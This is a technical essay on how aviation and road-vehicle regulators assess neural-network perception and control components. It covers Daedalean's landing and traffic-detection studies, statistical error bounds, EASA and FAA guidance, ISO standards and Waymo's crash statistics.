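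A risk ratio is an average over all encounters, so it can be low even if the system gives bad advice in some of them. During the system's development, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues looked for such cases by proving, under stated assumptions about how both aircraft move, when a given piece of advice keeps the aircraft apart. They then compared the proved conditions with the advice in the system's table and found conflicts. These conflicts helped the developers locate bad states, which are hard to find with random encounters if they are rare. The proof didn't show how often real aircraft would reach those states, so the developers still needed the simulations.

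### What changes with a camera

The FAA's rules for automatic landing allow a system, including one that uses vision, to find its path by sensing the runway's surface, lights or markings if the applicant can show that this is feasible. The developer of the taxiing system could partly follow the same process for approval, because the motion of an aircraft on its wheels is well understood and engineers can compare simulated and real runs.

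Extrapolating from tests is harder with images than with wind. The forces on an aircraft change smoothly with wind speed and direction, so an engineer can learn a good deal about landing in a 15-knot crosswind from a landing in a 12-knot one. TaxiNet steered well until the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture. A small change in the sun's angle might make a large difference to the network's estimate, so EASA's altitude rule has no obvious equivalent for shadows.

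The same problem affects the test that sets one variable to its worst value, because engineers need a list of variables and some idea of which values are bad. The FAA's list for landing includes a catch-all entry for any other parameter that may affect performance. Engineers can fill in that entry from the physics for a conventional autopilot, but for a neural network that uses camera images it might include tyre marks, puddles and fresh paint, and nobody knows whether the list is complete.

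A validated simulator is also harder to provide for a learned vision controller. The FAA's checklist for simulating automatic landings covers aerodynamics, wind and terrain, but not the appearance of the runway. A separate checklist, for simulators with a pilot at the controls, covers fog, rain, lighting and runway markings. The controller needs a simulator that covers both sets of features. Even then, the second checklist was written for human pilots, and an image that looks realistic to a pilot may still differ from a photograph in ways that affect a network's output.

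Monitoring in service is the condition the developer could most easily meet. If the system achieved the landing-roll rate of one excursion in a million runs, the example airport, with 200 runs a day, would have one about every 14 years. Smaller errors would reveal a problem sooner. If the aircraft drifted more than 4 metres from the centreline in one run in 1,000, there would be about 73 drifts a year, enough for a doubling of the rate to show within months. But the drifts would warn of excursions only if both had the same causes. A network that usually steers within a metre of the centreline would give no such warning before it mistook a crossing runway for its own.

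## The Daedalean studies of visual landing and traffic detection

Between 2019 and 2021, the Swiss company Daedalean ran three studies with aviation authorities on what it would take to trust a neural network that interprets camera images. By comparison, an autopilot that lands by radio beam gets its position from equipment whose errors engineers have measured for decades.

The first study, with EASA, ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and dealt with landing guidance. EASA called the resulting report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, a first major step in defining *learning assurance*, its extension of development assurance to components built from training data. The second study, also with EASA, ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and dealt with a network that detects other aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks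 (CoDANN) II*. The third study, with the FAA, tested the landing system in flight in Florida. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) report on it in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*.

The landing system's camera takes six images a second. One network finds the runway, and a second uses a 128-by-128-pixel crop around it to estimate six quantities, such as the point where the runway's edges would meet and the angle between them. Ordinary software combines these with the runway's width from a database to calculate the aircraft's position, and a filter smooths the result over time. Guidance starts about 2 nautical miles from the runway and stops at 0.3. The system can display the guidance to the pilot or, in a more ambitious version, send it straight to an autopilot.

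### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V, working down one side from requirements to code and up the other from tests of the code to tests of the aircraft. A reviewer learns little about a network with millions of parameters by reading its code, so EASA and Daedalean added a second path through data and training in the middle, which turns the V into a W.

1. **Requirements.** Engineers state what the network must do and in which conditions. One requirement is to identify runways in images whose average brightness lies between 30 and 140.
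2. **Data management.** They collect images, label them and divide them into training, validation and test sets. Daedalean's annotators labelled about 200,000 real images at some 20 seconds each, or more than 1,100 hours of work. Inspectors may accept or reject a batch of labels but not correct it.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training, engineers choose the candidate network designs, the error measures and the values that the network has to reach.
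4. **Training.** They train the candidates and compare them on the validation set.
5. **Learning process verification.** They run the chosen network on the test set, which nobody has used until now, and study its worst errors. Daedalean also blurred parts of the image to see what the network relied on, and found that it was mostly the runway's edges and corners and the horizon.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
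7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They test the converted network again, together with the filter and the other software.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** They check that nobody trained on the test set and that the data match the stated conditions.
9. **Requirements verification.** They test the finished component against its requirements, as for any other aircraft system.

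Several of these steps exist to keep the test set fresh, as the taxiing developer's runs had to be.

### From one image to one landing

Cima and colleagues grade the traffic detector's failures by severity. A failure is minor if the detector warns the pilot that it has stopped working, major if it gives no warning, and hazardous if it gives no warning while another aircraft is on a collision course. On an aircraft with no pilot, that last case is catastrophic. The milder grades for piloted aircraft are based on the assumption that the crew keep looking for traffic as carefully as they did before they had the detector, which may be optimistic.

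The grade determines the permitted failure rate per flight hour, but testing a network on images gives an error rate per image. EASA and Daedalean removed the fault trees and the tracking analysis from the public report for confidentiality, so outsiders can't check how they got from one rate to the other. Round numbers are enough to show the steps and where they can go wrong.

An approach takes about 90 seconds, or 540 images. If the network badly misjudged the runway in 1% of images, it would produce about five bad estimates on every approach without a filter. A simple filter could pass on a wrong position only after five bad images in a row. If errors are independent, the probability that any given five images are all bad is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. A run of five can begin almost anywhere among the 540 images, so the probability that the filter passes on a wrong position is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per approach.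 Under the FAA's rule for failures confined to one phase of flight, this counts as 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, within the 10⁻⁷ limit for a hazardous failure on a large aeroplane.

Nearly all of that improvement comes from assuming independence. Keep the error rate at 1%, but let a bad image be followed by another bad one 90% of the time. Bad stretches then last ten images on average, or 1.7 seconds. A new one begins about once in 1,000 images, which is 0.54 times per approach, and 0.9⁴ (66%) of them reach five images. The probability of a wrong position on an approach is now

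1 − e^(−0.54 × 0.66) ≈ 0.30.

To get back to 5 × 10⁻⁸, the filter would have to ignore bad estimates until there were 154 in a row, which would take 26 seconds of a 90-second approach. Both networks are wrong on 1% of images, so a test that only counts wrong images can't distinguish them.

Which of them is closer to a real network depends on what causes the errors. Cima and colleagues describe two possible causes. An error may be an isolated glitch that would vanish if a single pixel changed, and then the next image is no more likely than any other to produce one. Or the aircraft may be somewhere the training data hardly covered, or where the task is hard for any network. The aircraft moves only six or seven metres between images, so it is still there when the camera takes the next one.

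Balduzzi and colleagues therefore measured the errors' *autocorrelation time*, which is roughly the number of successive images that give as much information as one independent image. In the example with long bad stretches, it is about 19 images, so the 540 images of an approach give as much information as about 29 independent ones.

### What the filter has to be told

Daedalean uses a *Kalman filter*, which is more sophisticated than the rule about five images. It predicts the aircraft's next position from its motion, then corrects the prediction with the network's new estimate. The correction is larger when the network's estimated uncertainty is smaller. The standard form of the filter assumes that the network's errors average zero, that their size is known and that they are uncorrelated over time.

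If that last assumption fails, averaging can reduce the error much less. When each image gives an angle with an error of 0.5 degrees (one standard deviation), the average over 30 independent images has an error of 0.09 degrees. But if half of the variance comes from something that affects every image alike, such as glare, the average has an error of 0.36 degrees, and more images will not bring it below 0.35. A filter that assumes independence would still calculate an error of 0.09 degrees.

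The network's uncertainty estimates also have to be correct. Daedalean's system runs four copies of the second network, trained from different random starting points. Each copy estimates the size of its error, and the system adds the disagreement between copies to these estimates. That disagreement should grow when an image is unlike the training data. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the uncertainty estimates are correct, about 68% of errors fall within one estimated standard deviation.

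Balduzzi and colleagues checked this after 275 rounds of training, using images held out at random from the training flights and images of runways that were not in the training data.

| Estimate | Runways | Median error | 95% of errors are below | Errors within one reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the vanishing point in the image | familiar | 1.6 pixels | 16.8 pixels | 73% |
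| | new | 16.8 pixels | 292.4 pixels | 23% |
| Left-right angle | familiar | 0.4° | 1.8° | 78% |
| | new | 1.7° | 6.6° | 22% |
| Distance to the runway threshold in the image | familiar | 1.6 pixels | 18.3 pixels | 76% |
| | new | 17.3 pixels | 312.5 pixels | 27% |

On runways used in training, the network's uncertainty estimates were slightly too high, which is harmless. On new runways its errors were 4 to 17 times larger, and its uncertainty estimates were far too low. A filter that relied on them would give the most weight to unreliable estimates. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some aspects of the training runways and needed further development.

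The system also needs an *out-of-distribution detector* to catch images from outside the conditions that the training data represent, because no guarantee holds for them. Daedalean proposed simple checks on position, brightness, contrast and sharpness, and a check that rejects an image when the four networks' combined uncertainty is unusually high. This last check relies on the same uncertainty estimates that were too small on new runways, so it may miss some of the images it should reject.

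For the safety assessment, an engineer needs the probability that the detector misses an unsuitable image. Cima and colleagues explain that this probability is hard to establish because a colour image 512 pixels square consists of 786,432 numbers, and real scenes occupy a tiny, irregular part of the space of possible images. Engineers can reduce each image to a few measurements and test those. A measurement outside its expected range shows that the image is unsuitable, but an image can pass every such test and still be unlike anything in the training data.

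The two studies with EASA are also relevant to the plan to put a simple monitor and backup around the taxiing network. Cima and colleagues accept that a taxiing aircraft can brake but point out that a runway may be a dangerous place to stop. They doubt that the approach works in general. Recognising that a traffic detector has missed an aircraft, for example, requires something about as good at spotting aircraft as the detector itself. They would therefore give the network, filter and out-of-distribution detector together a high assurance level, and would not accept a monitor as a reason to lower it.

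### Bounds from theory and bounds from tests

Learning theory appears to offer a way to guarantee a network's performance from its training results. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the training data, the error on new images exceeds the error on the training images by less than a gap ε. The catch is the size of ε. In textbook bounds it grows roughly like

√(d/n),

where n is the number of independent training images and d measures how many different patterns the chosen family of networks could fit. For deep networks, d is at least of the order of the number of parameters.

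Each of Daedalean's four networks has about 2.25 million parameters, and the training set had about 195,000 labelled images. The square root of the ratio of parameters to images is about 3.4. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound that allows a gap of 3.4 between training error and true error gives no guarantee. Daedalean expanded the training set to about 100 million images by cropping, rotating and recolouring the originals, but altered copies of one photograph are not independent samples.

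A large test set avoids the problem because the network had no opportunity to memorise it. The size of the network drops out, and the gap is at most √(ln(1/δ)/2n). With 100,000 independent test images and 95% confidence, the true error rate is at most 0.4 percentage points above the measured one. If the developer also uses those images to choose among 100 networks, the figure rises only to 0.6. (EASA's later guidance still has an objective on generalisation bounds, which this kind of test can help to meet.)

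Independence matters as much here as it did for the filter. At 540 images an approach, 100,000 images come from about 185 approaches. If light and weather decide whether the network errs, and they hardly change during an approach, the developer has only about 185 independent samples and the 0.4 points become 9. The sample is even smaller for differences between runways, because Daedalean collected its images at only 14 airports. For the Florida flights, 40 approaches added about 20,000 images, most of them from a single runway direction.

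Daedalean did not collect a test set for the FAA study, citing cost, time and the fact that the system was still in design. Balduzzi and colleagues instead used the validation sets, which had about 2,000 images each. Some of those images were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image, which helps explain why the results on familiar runways look so good.

### The flights in Florida

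On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing made two flights from Melbourne, Florida, with FAA staff on board. A pilot from the avionics company Avidyne flew 18 approaches to four runways while the system displayed its guidance, some with deliberate swerves or at unusual angles. The out-of-distribution detector was switched off because Daedalean hadn't finished it.

| Runway | Seen in training? | Approaches | What happened |
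|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 approaches | 4 | Guidance on all four, with brief losses during hard turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | no | 4 | Guidance on two; none on the other two |
| Vero Beach 12R | no | 3 | Guidance on all three, into severe glare |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 approaches | 7 | Guidance began later as the light faded, but always more than 1 nautical mile out |

On the two failed approaches at Vero Beach, a parallel runway came into view first and the system could not determine which runway was the right one. Its estimated uncertainty was very high, so it gave no guidance. This failure is tolerable when a pilot can see the runway, but it would be much more serious for an aircraft with no other source of landing guidance.

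Other errors came with less warning. Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. On the first approach to Vero Beach 12R, it placed the aircraft slightly too low and too close because the database gave the wrong runway width. A database error persists for the entire approach, so filtering successive images cannot remove it, and it can occur even when the network interprets the images correctly.

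The FAA pilots also reported that in evening conditions the system failed to detect a runway they could see. It did not engage on the final landing back at Melbourne, but by then the light was well outside its stated operating limits.

A summary of the project in AVweb (2022) credited the system with robust performance on trained and untrained runways. It gave guidance on five of the seven approaches to untrained runways. Even if none of the 18 approaches counts as dangerously misleading, and they had been a random sample of ordinary flying, they would show with 95% confidence only that such failures occur on at most 15% of approaches. The flights usefully exposed some faults, but they were far too few to estimate a rate like the one in a million that authorities expect of conventional autoland.

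Balduzzi and colleagues measured perception in an open loop. A human pilot steered throughout, so the system's errors never affected the aircraft's path or the camera's later images. The study's results could supply the error model for a reachability analysis, but they contain no ε for the aircraft leaving its approach path. To get one, an analyst would have to connect the estimates to an autopilot and run the whole loop, including the last 0.3 nautical miles, which the study left out.

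### From the studies to a product

Cima and colleagues warn readers against drawing from their report "any expectations with respect to any future certification or approval whatsoever". The FAA report also carries a notice that it isn't FAA policy. Daedalean had not built the flight computer or its software to certification standards. Cima and colleagues defer some questions, including how to handle a network that its developer retrains after approval.

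The Daedalean studies found a kind of fault that an average error rate would have hidden. According to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*, the traffic detector mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. It had trained on pictures of the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a pylon shaped much like the cone.

In December 2021, Daedalean applied for approval to install the traffic detector on existing aircraft. By its account, the FAA and EASA each responded in April 2022 with a formal document on how they would treat the application. The company planned to have both the detector and the landing display certified to development assurance level C in 2023, and a version that controls the aircraft in an emergency certified to level B in 2024. Avionics News (2023) reported that Honeywell had agreed to joint testing with Daedalean and that Honeywell's venture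 fund had bought a stake in the company. In 2025, the European defence and aerospace company Destinus announced that it was buying Daedalean.

### A different argument for a similar system

The FAA has continued to look for ways to assess such networks. In July 2026 it published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* by Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for GE Aerospace. The paper still starts from the position that existing standards may not be adequate for machine learning.

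The hypothetical system that Paul and colleagues studied resembles the taxiing aircraft more closely than Daedalean's does. After touchdown, cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway, a network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance and heading relative to the centreline, and an autopilot steers it back to the middle. Paul and colleagues chose this system from four candidates by scoring them, giving the highest weight to criteria including the complexity of the AI and no weight to existing verification evidence. They assumed the strictest assurance level, A, to test their method harder, because they had previously tried it only on a level D system, whose failure would have minor consequences.

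The method uses the *Overarching Properties*, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative way to show compliance. Where the W-shaped process prescribes activities, this approach asks the applicant to argue that the product has three properties:

- *Intent*: the written definition of what the system should do matches what its users need.
- *Correctness*: the system does what the definition requires in all foreseeable operating conditions.
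- *Innocuity*: any part of the system that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

For the taxiing aircraft, the intent argument would have to justify the 8-metre limit and the choice of airport. The 13,809 clean runs would support correctness, together with evidence that the simulator and its mix of conditions are realistic. Innocuity is harder to show, because nobody can identify the parts of a trained network that the taxiing task doesn't need, whereas a reviewer can search handwritten code for lines that no requirement calls for.

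Daedalean's data and training records could serve as premises in such an argument, so an applicant could use both approaches. With either approach, the failure-rate target still has to come from the hazard assessment.

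## What aviation authorities accept from learned components

As of late 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA has a finished rule for approving a neural network on an aircraft. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the agencies' strategies as opposites. EASA writes general guidance and then applies it to products, while the FAA agrees on evidence for one product at a time and expects general standards to follow. The three writers work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they see the question from the applicant's side.

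Certifiers of ordinary software ask for *structural coverage*, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised and is unrelated to coverage in the statistical sense. This measure is of little use to either authority for neural networks, because every neuron takes part to some degree in every calculation, so a single test image can give 100% structural coverage. Certifiers need another way to judge whether the testing is adequate, and EASA's includes a statistical bound.

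### The bound EASA asks for

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, which gives guidance on machine learning. The paper isn't binding, but EASA can refer to it when it sets conditions for a particular project. Its examples include an automatic taxiing system that EASA studied with Boeing.

The paper's objective LM-04 asks the applicant for quantifiable generalisation bounds. Such a bound usually has the form

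P(gap < ε) > 1−δ,

where the gap is the generalisation gap between training data and new data, and δ corresponds to β in a coverage claim. Suppose the taxiing network gets the heading wrong on 2% of its training images, and the developer shows that the gap is below 0.5 percentage points with δ = 0.05. The error rate on new images is then below 2.5%, with 95% confidence. An assessor who took ε for the error rate would put it at 0.5%, five times too low.

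The classic way to get such a bound before any testing uses the *VC dimension*, d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of examples that a family of networks can label in every possible way. For a network that sorts images into two classes, such as "pointing left" and "pointing right", and trains on n independent images, the bound is

ε = √( [d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / n ).

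A network with a million parameters has a d of at least about a million. With a million training images and δ = 0.05, the sum in square brackets is 1,693,147 + 4.4, and ε is 1.30. Like the rough figure of 3.4 for Daedalean's networks, this guarantees nothing. Ten million images would reduce ε to 0.63, which is still useless. To reach 0.01, the developer would need about 135 billion images, or more than 700 years of recording at six images a second.

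The bound is this loose because it has to hold for any data, including data nothing like images of real runways. For example, a large network can fit randomly labelled images perfectly and then get half of the new ones wrong.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants typically support LM-04 with both extensive testing and theoretical analysis, and a later objective, LM-14, has them check the anticipated bound on the test set. As the Daedalean figures showed, a fresh test set can give a tight bound even when theory doesn't.

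Even a tight bound of this kind applies to individual images, while the hazard is defined over whole runs. The bound can support learning assurance for the network, but the safety assessment of the whole system still requires the 13,809 closed-loop runs.

### Looking for ways to comply

EASA set an objective before anyone had a settled method of meeting it. The European Union then paid €1.475 million for the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project, which looked for concrete means of compliance from May 2022 to May 2024. The French testing laboratory LNE worked on data, Airbus Protect on generalisation, and the software company Numalis on robustness.

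In slides on the project from its July 2024 AI conference, EASA (2024) describes the completeness and representativeness of data as issues that "often go unaddressed" and reports a notable lack of tools for either. The taxiing developer would need such tools to compare the mix of conditions in simulation with the mix at the airport.

One of MLEAP's test cases, a program that transcribes air traffic controllers' speech, shows how little data there can be. The program had to handle French and Chinese accents, and Airbus had 150 hours of recordings with those accents. The only public collection listed with Australian speakers was 66 minutes long and included four other accents. An average error rate over all the recordings would reveal very little about how the program handles an Australian controller.

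Another case was ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for drones. It uses 45 networks, each covering part of the range of encounters. The networks have to behave like the reference system, so an engineer can check their output for any encounter by looking up the right answer. A taxiing network has no such reference, so somebody has to measure where the aircraft was when the camera took each picture.

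EASA has also looked at proof in *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study with Collins Aerospace. Engineers applied formal methods, with supporting statistical techniques, to a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. They could check the network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended, against several of the Concept Paper's objectives. Maintenance staff on the ground use the network's output, so a bad estimate doesn't feed back into the next input as it does on a taxiway. The study supports using proof for properties of a network, but it doesn't show how to prove where an aircraft will go.

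### The limit at level C

EASA won't at first accept statistical evidence, however good, for the most critical learned components. Its initial policy, as Bezzecchi and colleagues quote it, allows only applications whose learned constituents "do not include IDAL A or B" items, where IDAL is the development assurance level of a single item of software or hardware. The developer must also have trained the network offline on labelled examples.

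For the taxiing aircraft, this makes the severity of an excursion even more important than it was for the failure-rate target. A major failure condition normally requires level C, and a hazardous one requires level B. If the authority accepts that leaving the taxiway at 10 knots is major, the developer can apply. If it decides that the excursion is hazardous and assigns the network level B, EASA's initial policy excludes the network, even after 300 million clean runs.

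EASA allows no reduction merely because the network is one part of a larger system. If the developer tried to get round the limit by adding the independent monitor and braking backup, the safety assessment would have to show that a wrong estimate now leads only to an unplanned stop. The engineers who worked on the traffic detector with EASA were sceptical of that kind of argument.

The planned industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, has the same limit. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, is drafting it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers networks trained offline on labelled data, up to level C, so an applicant whose hazard assessment calls for level A or B can't use it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the authorities, could not agree on guidance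 for those two levels.

The standard is also late. A first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and it lists another committee meeting on 7 December.

Two statements in the 2025 slides seem to conflict, but they are compatible if the tolerated error rate is part of the requirement. The first treats a deployed network as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The second equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A requirement could allow the network to misjudge the heading on at most 1% of images, and the network either meets it or doesn't. A pass-or-fail system can therefore include a probabilistic claim, but the developer has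 to state the tolerated rate as a requirement before testing, because a measured error rate alone doesn't show that the network is good enough.

EASA worries that the draft won't be ready in time for EASA's own rules. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and gives too little attention to the finished network. That objection should encourage anyone making a coverage claim, because test runs are evidence about the finished network, but it doesn't mean that the FAA has given up development assurance.

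### The cruise-level adviser

The FAA settles new questions in *issue papers*, which record its agreement with an applicant on one project. In its 2024 roadmap for AI, the FAA favours starting with low-criticality functions, such as level D advice to pilots, and moving to more critical ones as experience grows. It also distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service, and limits the first approvals to learned systems.

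In an early case, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to replace the slow conventional algorithm in its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot. Collins chose this function for the trial because the risk was low. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is design assurance level D.

Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design, the conditions it would operate in, the training data and how Collins had collected and prepared them, and the test results against the requirements for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how evidence of this kind could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded the agreement in issue paper SP06883WI-Q. The issue paper applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for equipment. The network had to meet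 the usual level D requirements even though it was only part of a larger program.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that networks can be certified under existing processes. The agreement supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because an issue paper settles which evidence will count and the equipment still has to pass. The case was also unusually easy because the old algorithm could supply the right answer for any test input.

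None of the evidence listed for the Collins case is a reachable set, and the function didn't need one because it only advises a pilot, who controls the aircraft's path. The bearing estimator in EASA's study didn't steer anything either. A developer of a taxiing controller can cite both as examples of authorities working with statistical evidence about a network, but neither is a precedent for accepting a probabilistic bound on where a learned controller will take an aircraft.

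### What the FAA wants to know about a network

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them. The last column applies the six characteristics to the taxiing network.

| Characteristic | What the FAA means by it | For the taxiing network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | Errors in position and heading on labelled images |
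| Behaviour | Outputs inside the design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Estimates in daylight, and also in fog or snow |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | Error rate on new images |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output calculation is | Confidence in that error rate, or the uncertainty of each estimate |
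| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | The shift in estimated heading when a shadow appears |
| Data completeness | The modelling data must cover the valid input values | Images from every position and light level |

The FAA's description of level of confidence could mean 1−β, the reliability of the test method. It could equally mean a figure that the network attaches to each output, like the uncertainty estimates that turned out far too small on Daedalean's new runways. An applicant therefore shouldn't assume that expected error and level of confidence are the two numbers in a coverage claim, and should settle which meaning applies in the issue paper before collecting any data.

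The taxiing developer's clean runs also provide no evidence for most of the six characteristics in the table. A network could pass all 13,809 runs and still change its estimate wildly when a few pixels change in a way the simulator never produced. All six characteristics are properties of the model, so the FAA would still need a separate argument about the closed loop.

The FAA's research extends beyond level D, and the GE Aerospace study it published in July 2026 assumed a level A system. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 report on a three-year American project, reports that AI and machine learning have great potential in flight control and collision avoidance, but that it is still uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence.

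### European rules in draft

EASA has begun turning its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposed set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which requires aviation rules to take account of the Act's demands on high-risk systems. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had yet to publish its responses in September. A second proposal will add the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

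The first proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA calls these Levels 1 and 2 on its scale of autonomy, which is separate from development assurance levels A to E. A taxiing system that steers while a pilot watches and can take over would be Level 2. With limited or no human intervention in real time, it would be Level 3, which the proposal leaves out. The pilot must also be able to monitor the system and take over effectively. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) warned that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

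Level 3 appears in the proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, which EASA (2026) published on 3 June 2026 and opened for comment until 12 August. Issue 3 also extends the guidance to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge, and to *reinforcement learning*, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards.

Researchers often make reachability claims about controllers trained by reinforcement learning, so the extension to that kind of training matters. TaxiNet fits the existing guidance because it learned from labelled images and passes its estimates to a handwritten steering rule, but a network trained to steer by reinforcement learning in a simulator would not fit. The first edition of ED-324 also excludes such controllers, and EUROCAE doesn't expect to finish analysing what they would need until June 2027.

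Issue 3 may also loosen the limit on critical components slightly. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post about the paper's opening chapters, describes a proposed credit for "net safety benefit". An applicant who shows that a system makes operations safer overall could, with an EASA board's approval, lower the system's required assurance level by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures. If the final text keeps this credit and the limit at level C, a taxiing system whose failure counts as hazardous might move from B to C and become eligible. To get the credit, the developer would have to find out how often human pilots leave the taxiway under the same conditions and compare that with the system's rate.

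## Road vehicles: mileage, scenario testing and safety cases

Authorities already collect much of the data needed to compare driverless cars with human drivers. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, and the government estimates how many miles people drive. Arguments about driverless cars therefore tend to start from this comparison rather than from an absolute limit such as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

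American law also leaves more to the company. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal agency approves a driverless system before it goes on the road. Some states, including California, do require permits.

### How the standards divide the work

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions, such as a camera that freezes. A camera and network can also work as designed and still mistake a white lorry for the sky. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the *safety of the intended functionality*, covers that kind of hazard, which ISO 26262 does not. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to components built with AI, including their training data.

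| Standard | What it covers | Where it admits statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | Rates of random hardware failure; the service record of a part already in use |
| ISO 21448 | Unsafe behaviour without a fault | Validation targets and the estimate of residual risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | Measured performance against the component's own requirements |
| UL 4600 | The whole autonomous product | Any claim in the safety case |

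At its strictest grade, ISO 26262 accepts a part on its service record only after 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident, a record that no newly trained network has. That number of hours follows from the zero-failure rule for an incident rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 70% confidence, since ln(1/0.3) is about 1.2.

The taxiing developer's kind of claim fits best under ISO 21448. The developer first chooses an acceptance criterion, which is a tolerable rate of harm, and then derives a validation target, such as a number of hours to drive without a certain dangerous behaviour. If A is the tolerable rate of harm, the permitted rate of the behaviour is

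R = A / (P_E × P_C × P_S).

P_E is the probability that someone is exposed when the behaviour occurs, P_C is the probability that they can't avoid a collision, and P_S is the probability that the collision is severe.

Suppose an emergency braking system sometimes brakes hard for no reason, and the developer accepts one serious injury from this in 10⁸ hours of driving. Another car is close behind 5% of the time, its driver fails to stop in time in 10% of those cases, and 1% of the collisions seriously injure someone. The system can then brake falsely once in 5,000 hours and still meet the target. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 15,000 hours of driving without false braking, which 50 cars driving ten hours a day would complete in a month.

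The three probabilities must be estimated for the moments when the system brakes falsely, not for driving in general. If reflections from other cars trigger the fault, it will occur mostly in heavy traffic, where another car may be close behind half the time rather than 5%. The permitted rate is then ten times lower, and the test takes 150,000 hours. A developer who still uses 5% is treating false braking as independent of traffic, which is the same mistake as multiplying the overall failure rates of a network and its backup.

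ISO 21448 also separates known scenarios from unknown ones. Engineers can test a known scenario directly, for example by simulating a car that cuts in at many different speeds and distances. For scenarios that nobody has thought of, the main evidence comes from driving on a representative mix of roads, but collecting enough of it is known to require a very large number of miles.

### 275 million miles

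In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse:

n = ln(1−0.95) / ln(1−1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

This is the zero-failure rule applied to miles instead of taxi runs. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years of driving without a death. Measuring a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that cars with a death rate 20% lower than the human rate are safer, with an 80% chance that the test succeeds, would take 11 billion. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

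Lorenzo Strigini, one of the developers of conservative Bayesian inference, defended the conclusion in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He wrote that the calculation is right if mileage without accidents is the only evidence, but that it assumes that the system and its use do not change. This assumption is hard to meet because companies keep updating their software, and strictly speaking, each release starts a new mileage count.

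### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crash counts next to an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The human estimate comes from police records and official mileage in the areas where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the count of injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of them to the police.

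The counts below follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals treat the human estimate as exact and include only random variation in Waymo's own count.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
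| a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

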